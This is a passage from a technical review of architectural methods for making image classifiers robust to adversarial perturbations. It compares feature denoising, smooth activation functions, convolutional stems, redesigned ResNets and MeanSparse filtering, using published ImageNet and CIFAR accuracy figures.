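Xie and colleagues added four Gaussian blocks to a ResNet-152, one after each of its four groups of layers. They trained it on ImageNet using only attacked images, made with 30 steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 16/256. The table compares this model with a plain ResNet-152. Both robust accuracies were measured under PGD with the same budget.

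| Network | Standard accuracy, standard training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy gap | Robust accuracy, 10 steps | Robust accuracy, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.91% | 62.32% | 16.6 points | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 79.08% | 65.30% | 13.8 points | 55.7% | 42.6% |

In adversarial training, the denoising blocks raised standard accuracy by 3.0 points and robust accuracy by a little more. In standard training they added only 0.17 points, and networks with the other types of block that Xie and colleagues tried stayed within about 0.2 points of the plain network's accuracy. The gap in standard accuracy between the two kinds of training therefore narrowed by 2.8 points, or about a sixth.

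Xie and Yuille later nearly matched the gain in robust accuracy from feature denoising just by adjusting batch normalisation, but they needed more than twice as many layers for a similar gain in standard accuracy. The gain in standard accuracy is therefore the more distinctive result of the denoising experiment.

### Separating the filter from the extra layers

Adding blocks also makes a network larger. To check whether size explained the improvement, Xie and colleagues trained a network with four "null" blocks, which keep the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but have no filter. Null blocks have the same number of parameters as blocks with a mean, median or dot-product filter. They also trained a network with four extra ordinary ResNet blocks, for a total of 164 layers.

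Every type of filter gave higher robust accuracy than null or ordinary blocks under PGD with up to 100 steps. The Gaussian version was only slightly better than the dot-product one, so its extra parameters seem to matter little.

Xie and colleagues tested the networks with black-box attacks, which are made without access to the network. They used the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, with a budget of 32/256, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The plain network scored 43.1%, the null version (the extra layers without the filter) 44.1%, and the dot-product version 46.2%. This suggests that about a third of the 3.1-point improvement came from the extra layers and two thirds from the filter.

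The local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4% in this test, no better than the null blocks. Since local filters also reduce noise, the non-local filters may help partly because they connect distant parts of the image, which would be an advantage of attention in general.

The filter's benefit also depends on the rest of the block. Without the 1×1 convolution, robust accuracy fell from 55.7% to 52.1% under 10-step PGD, slightly below the plain network's 52.5%, and from 45.5% to 36.8% under 100-step PGD. Without the residual connection, training failed.

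These comparisons are of robust accuracy. Xie and colleagues report standard accuracy after adversarial training only for the plain network and the Gaussian version, so some of that 3.0-point gain could come from added size. They also trained each robust network only once, and repeated only the standard training of the plain ResNet-152. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gain in robust accuracy, since changing the batch size in Xie and Yuille's experiments changed robust accuracy by only 1.4 points.

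### Attacks that can choose any wrong class

All the PGD tests of the denoising network used a targeted attack, like Xie and Yuille's, that tries to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class. The robust accuracies in the table are therefore higher than the usual untargeted attack would give at the same perturbation limit, even though that limit was four times the usual one for ImageNet.

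Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, compared the denoising network with other models under untargeted attacks, which raise the score of whichever wrong class is strongest at each step. They used 1,000 images to test the published network at 16/255 and a version they had retrained at 4/255. A ResNet-152 trained with their own method, which penalises curvature in the loss, reached 47% robust accuracy at 4/255. They report this as a record, which implies that the retrained denoising network scored lower.

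A better training method can evidently achieve more than the denoising blocks, but this comparison doesn't show whether the blocks help when the training method stays the same.

*Local Relation Networks for Image Recognition* (2019) makes a closer comparison, using a related design whose layers weight positions by comparing learned "keys" and "queries", as attention does. After adversarial training on ImageNet, a 26-layer network of this kind had robust accuracy 6.3 points higher than a ResNet-26 under targeted attacks and 12.4 points higher under untargeted ones. It also beat a ResNet-50, by 0.8 and 4.3 points, although the ResNet-50 needs about twice as much computation and has higher standard accuracy after ordinary training. So the advantage of attention-like layers isn't limited to targeted attacks, and here it was larger under untargeted ones.

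### Smoother activation functions

Most convolutional networks pass the output of each layer through the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses gradients both to make the attacks and to adjust the parameters. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that this jump harmed both steps.

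To test this, they kept ReLU for computing a ResNet-50's outputs but calculated gradients as if the network used a smooth approximation, softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/α) · ln(1 + exp(αx)), with α = 10

The models were trained on ImageNet with single-step attacks and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy under 200-step PGD with the same budget.

| Where training used the smooth gradient | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
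|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In making attacks | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In adjusting parameters | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks compute their outputs in the same way, have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same images. When only the parameter updates used the smooth gradient, standard and robust accuracy both rose, and the loss on the training images fell from 2.71 to 2.59. Ordinary adversarial training had therefore missed a better solution that the same network could represent. Since neither capacity nor data can explain the difference, this is unusually clear evidence for the claim about methods.

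The smooth gradient also raised accuracy in standard training, from 76.8% to 77.0%, so the accuracy gap narrowed only from 8.0 to 7.6 points. Using the smooth gradient only to make attacks strengthened them, which raised robust accuracy but lowered standard accuracy. Training the ReLU network for twice as long instead raised standard accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

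Replacing ReLU entirely worked better. SiLU is a smooth function that multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, which grows with the input. With SiLU, the ResNet-50 reached 69.7% standard accuracy, a gain of 0.9 points, and 42.3% robust accuracy, a gain of 9.3 points.

Smoothness itself seems to improve robustness. Xie and colleagues tested ELU, an activation function that is smooth at one value of its parameter and develops a sharper kink as that value increases. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% at the smooth value to 33.2% at the value with the sharpest kink. With a variant that stays smooth at every value, it fell by at most half a point.

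The largest network, EfficientNet-L1, had 82.2% standard accuracy after adversarial training and 84.1% after standard training, a gap of only 1.9 points. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 58.6%. But the standard baseline was probably low, because the smaller EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.5% with ordinary training in the AdvProp experiments, and 85.2% with AdvProp. The gap between the robust network and the AdvProp-trained B7 is 3.0 points.

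On CIFAR-10 the results depend on the activation function and the training method. With a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, Xie and colleagues found that softplus raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points and barely changed standard accuracy, whereas SiLU and ELU did considerable harm. They suspect that the training settings didn't suit these two functions.

Qin and colleagues also compared ReLU with softplus in a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy with an attack that tries every wrong class. In ordinary adversarial training, softplus raised robust accuracy from 46.89% to 49.79% and lowered standard accuracy by 0.3 points. With TRADES, it raised standard accuracy from 86.25% to 88.11% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points.

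### Overlapping patches at the input

The first layers of a network, called its stem, reduce the image to a coarser grid. A vision transformer usually does this in one step by cutting the image into separate 16-by-16-pixel patches. A convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually, with filters whose windows overlap. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared both kinds of stem in a vision transformer (ViT-S), a modern convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T) and a hybrid with the transformer's layout but convolutional layers (Isotropic ConvNeXt-S).

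All the networks were trained against L-infinity attacks of up to 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget and under L2 attacks of size 2, which were not used in training.

| Network | Stem | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L-infinity | Robust accuracy, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patches | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
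| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patches | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S | Patches | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% |

The convolutional stem raised both standard and robust accuracy in every pair, with the largest gains in the transformer. The increase in size is very unlikely to be the reason, since the new stem adds 3.3% to the transformer's parameters and 0.1% to ConvNeXt-T's. Robust accuracy improved especially under L2 attacks, by 10 to 13 points.

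Singh and colleagues also gave the networks standard training, which makes it possible to estimate the accuracy gap. Averaged over the three designs, the gap is about 10.3 points with patches and 8.0 with convolutional stems. Most of the difference comes from the higher standard accuracy of networks with convolutional stems after adversarial training. The rest comes from their slightly lower accuracy after standard training, perhaps because they were retrained only briefly with the new stems.

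For the larger ConvNeXt-B, however, the convolutional stem left L-infinity robustness unchanged and lowered standard accuracy by 0.3 points after 50 passes through the training data. For ConvNeXt-T, the training recipe mattered more than the stem. With patches and random initial parameters, the model reached only 64.0% standard and 37.1% robust accuracy after 50 passes. It reached the 72.4% and 48.6% in the table when training started from an ordinary trained network, used more strongly varied images and ran for 300 passes.

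A trade-off remained even with the improved design and recipe. When Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem against a three-step attack instead of a two-step one, robust accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points and standard accuracy fell by 0.7.

Bunzel says this network comes within 1.02 points of the median standard ImageNet accuracy among models without extra data. That seems to be a mistake. The median is 82.5%, which would put the network's standard accuracy at 81.48%, the same as that of MixedNUTS. The highest standard accuracy that Singh and colleagues report for their ConvNeXt-B is 77.7%, with enlarged test images.

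### Several changes at once

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) combined such changes in a ResNet-50 while keeping its size almost constant. They first made the network deeper and narrower, then delayed part of the downsampling in the stem and widened the stem. Next they added squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel according to its average response across the image, and finally they replaced ReLU with SiLU.

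The table gives the cumulative results on ImageNet after fast adversarial training, with robust accuracy measured under 10-step PGD at 4/255. Each figure is an average over three training runs, each evaluated three times.

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 million | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + deeper and narrower | 25.8 million | 57.85% | 33.87% |
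| + new stem | 25.9 million | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 million | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU | 26.2 million | 62.02% | 39.65% |

Standard accuracy rose by 6.0 points and robust accuracy by 9.1. The standard deviations are at most about half a point, so only the stem's 0.15-point gain in standard accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance. When a stronger attack was used in training, the redesigned ResNet-50 improved from 63.87% to 70.17% in standard accuracy and from 34.96% to 44.14% under AutoAttack.

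A larger network, WideResNet-101-2, gives even better evidence that design can matter more than size. The redesigned version has 104 million parameters instead of 127 million, but its standard accuracy was 4.1 points higher and its robust accuracy 6.9 points higher.

The accuracy gap probably shrank by less than these gains in standard accuracy, because the redesigned network would also be more accurate than a ResNet-50 under ordinary training. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, for example, are known to help there too.

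The improvements were smaller on the CIFAR datasets, where Peng and colleagues compared 23 pairs of networks at 8/255. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 23, and standard accuracy rose in 21, usually by less than a point. In the worst case, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, standard accuracy fell by 1.4 points and robust accuracy rose by 1.5.

More training data seems to reduce the benefit of redesign. For a WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic images, the new design raised standard accuracy by 0.34 percentage points and robust accuracy by 1.31. With 50 million synthetic images, the gains were only 0.02 and 0.38. The training schedule also changed with the larger set, so the extra data may not be the only cause.

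### Removing small variations after training

Feature denoising requires a new round of adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, instead filter the features of a network that has already had it, without changing its parameters. They pass the training images through the network once to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. Then, before every activation function, they apply this rule to each value a:

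output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.2, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2, and a value of 3 stays the same. The reasoning is that values near the mean are common and carry little information about the image, but an attacker can combine many small changes to them. Amini and colleagues use one α for the whole network and choose the value that gives the most robustness without noticeably lowering standard accuracy.

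Applied to the leading robust networks of the time, the rule improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budgets:

| Dataset and norm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 59.56% | 62.12% |

Bunzel lists the altered CIFAR-10 network for L-infinity at 93.6% standard accuracy, compared with 93.68% for the original. The method improves robustness but leaves the gap in standard accuracy almost unchanged.

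These gains need a careful check because the rule is flat around the mean, so no gradient passes through the values it replaces. Amini and colleagues apply the rule after training because it would block the gradients that training needs. It can also block an attacker's gradients, which can make the model seem more robust than it is. AutoAttack offers some protection against this because one of its attacks uses no gradients, but an attack that replaces the flat section with a smooth slope would be a more demanding test.

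### Transformers and convolutional networks

Transformers use the same attention calculation as the Gaussian denoising filter, but the ImageNet results don't show that they consistently have a smaller trade-off than convolutional networks. Singh and colleagues compared the transformer ViT-B with the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, giving both convolutional stems and equally long adversarial training. ViT-B reached 76.30% standard and 54.66% robust accuracy, and ConvNeXt-B reached 75.90% and 56.14%. ViT-B was much better against L2 attacks, at 56.30% compared with 49.12%.

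On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer that Wu, Song and colleagues trained in 2025 has a clearer lead in standard accuracy, 2.2 points above the MeanSparse network, while its robust accuracy is 0.3 points lower. The two networks were also trained differently, so attention may not be the cause of the difference in accuracy.

Bunzel's matched comparison can't isolate the effect of these designs either, because its robust transformer has a convolutional stem and its standard one doesn't. If the stem would also improve the standard model's accuracy, the comparison understates the accuracy lost to robust training.
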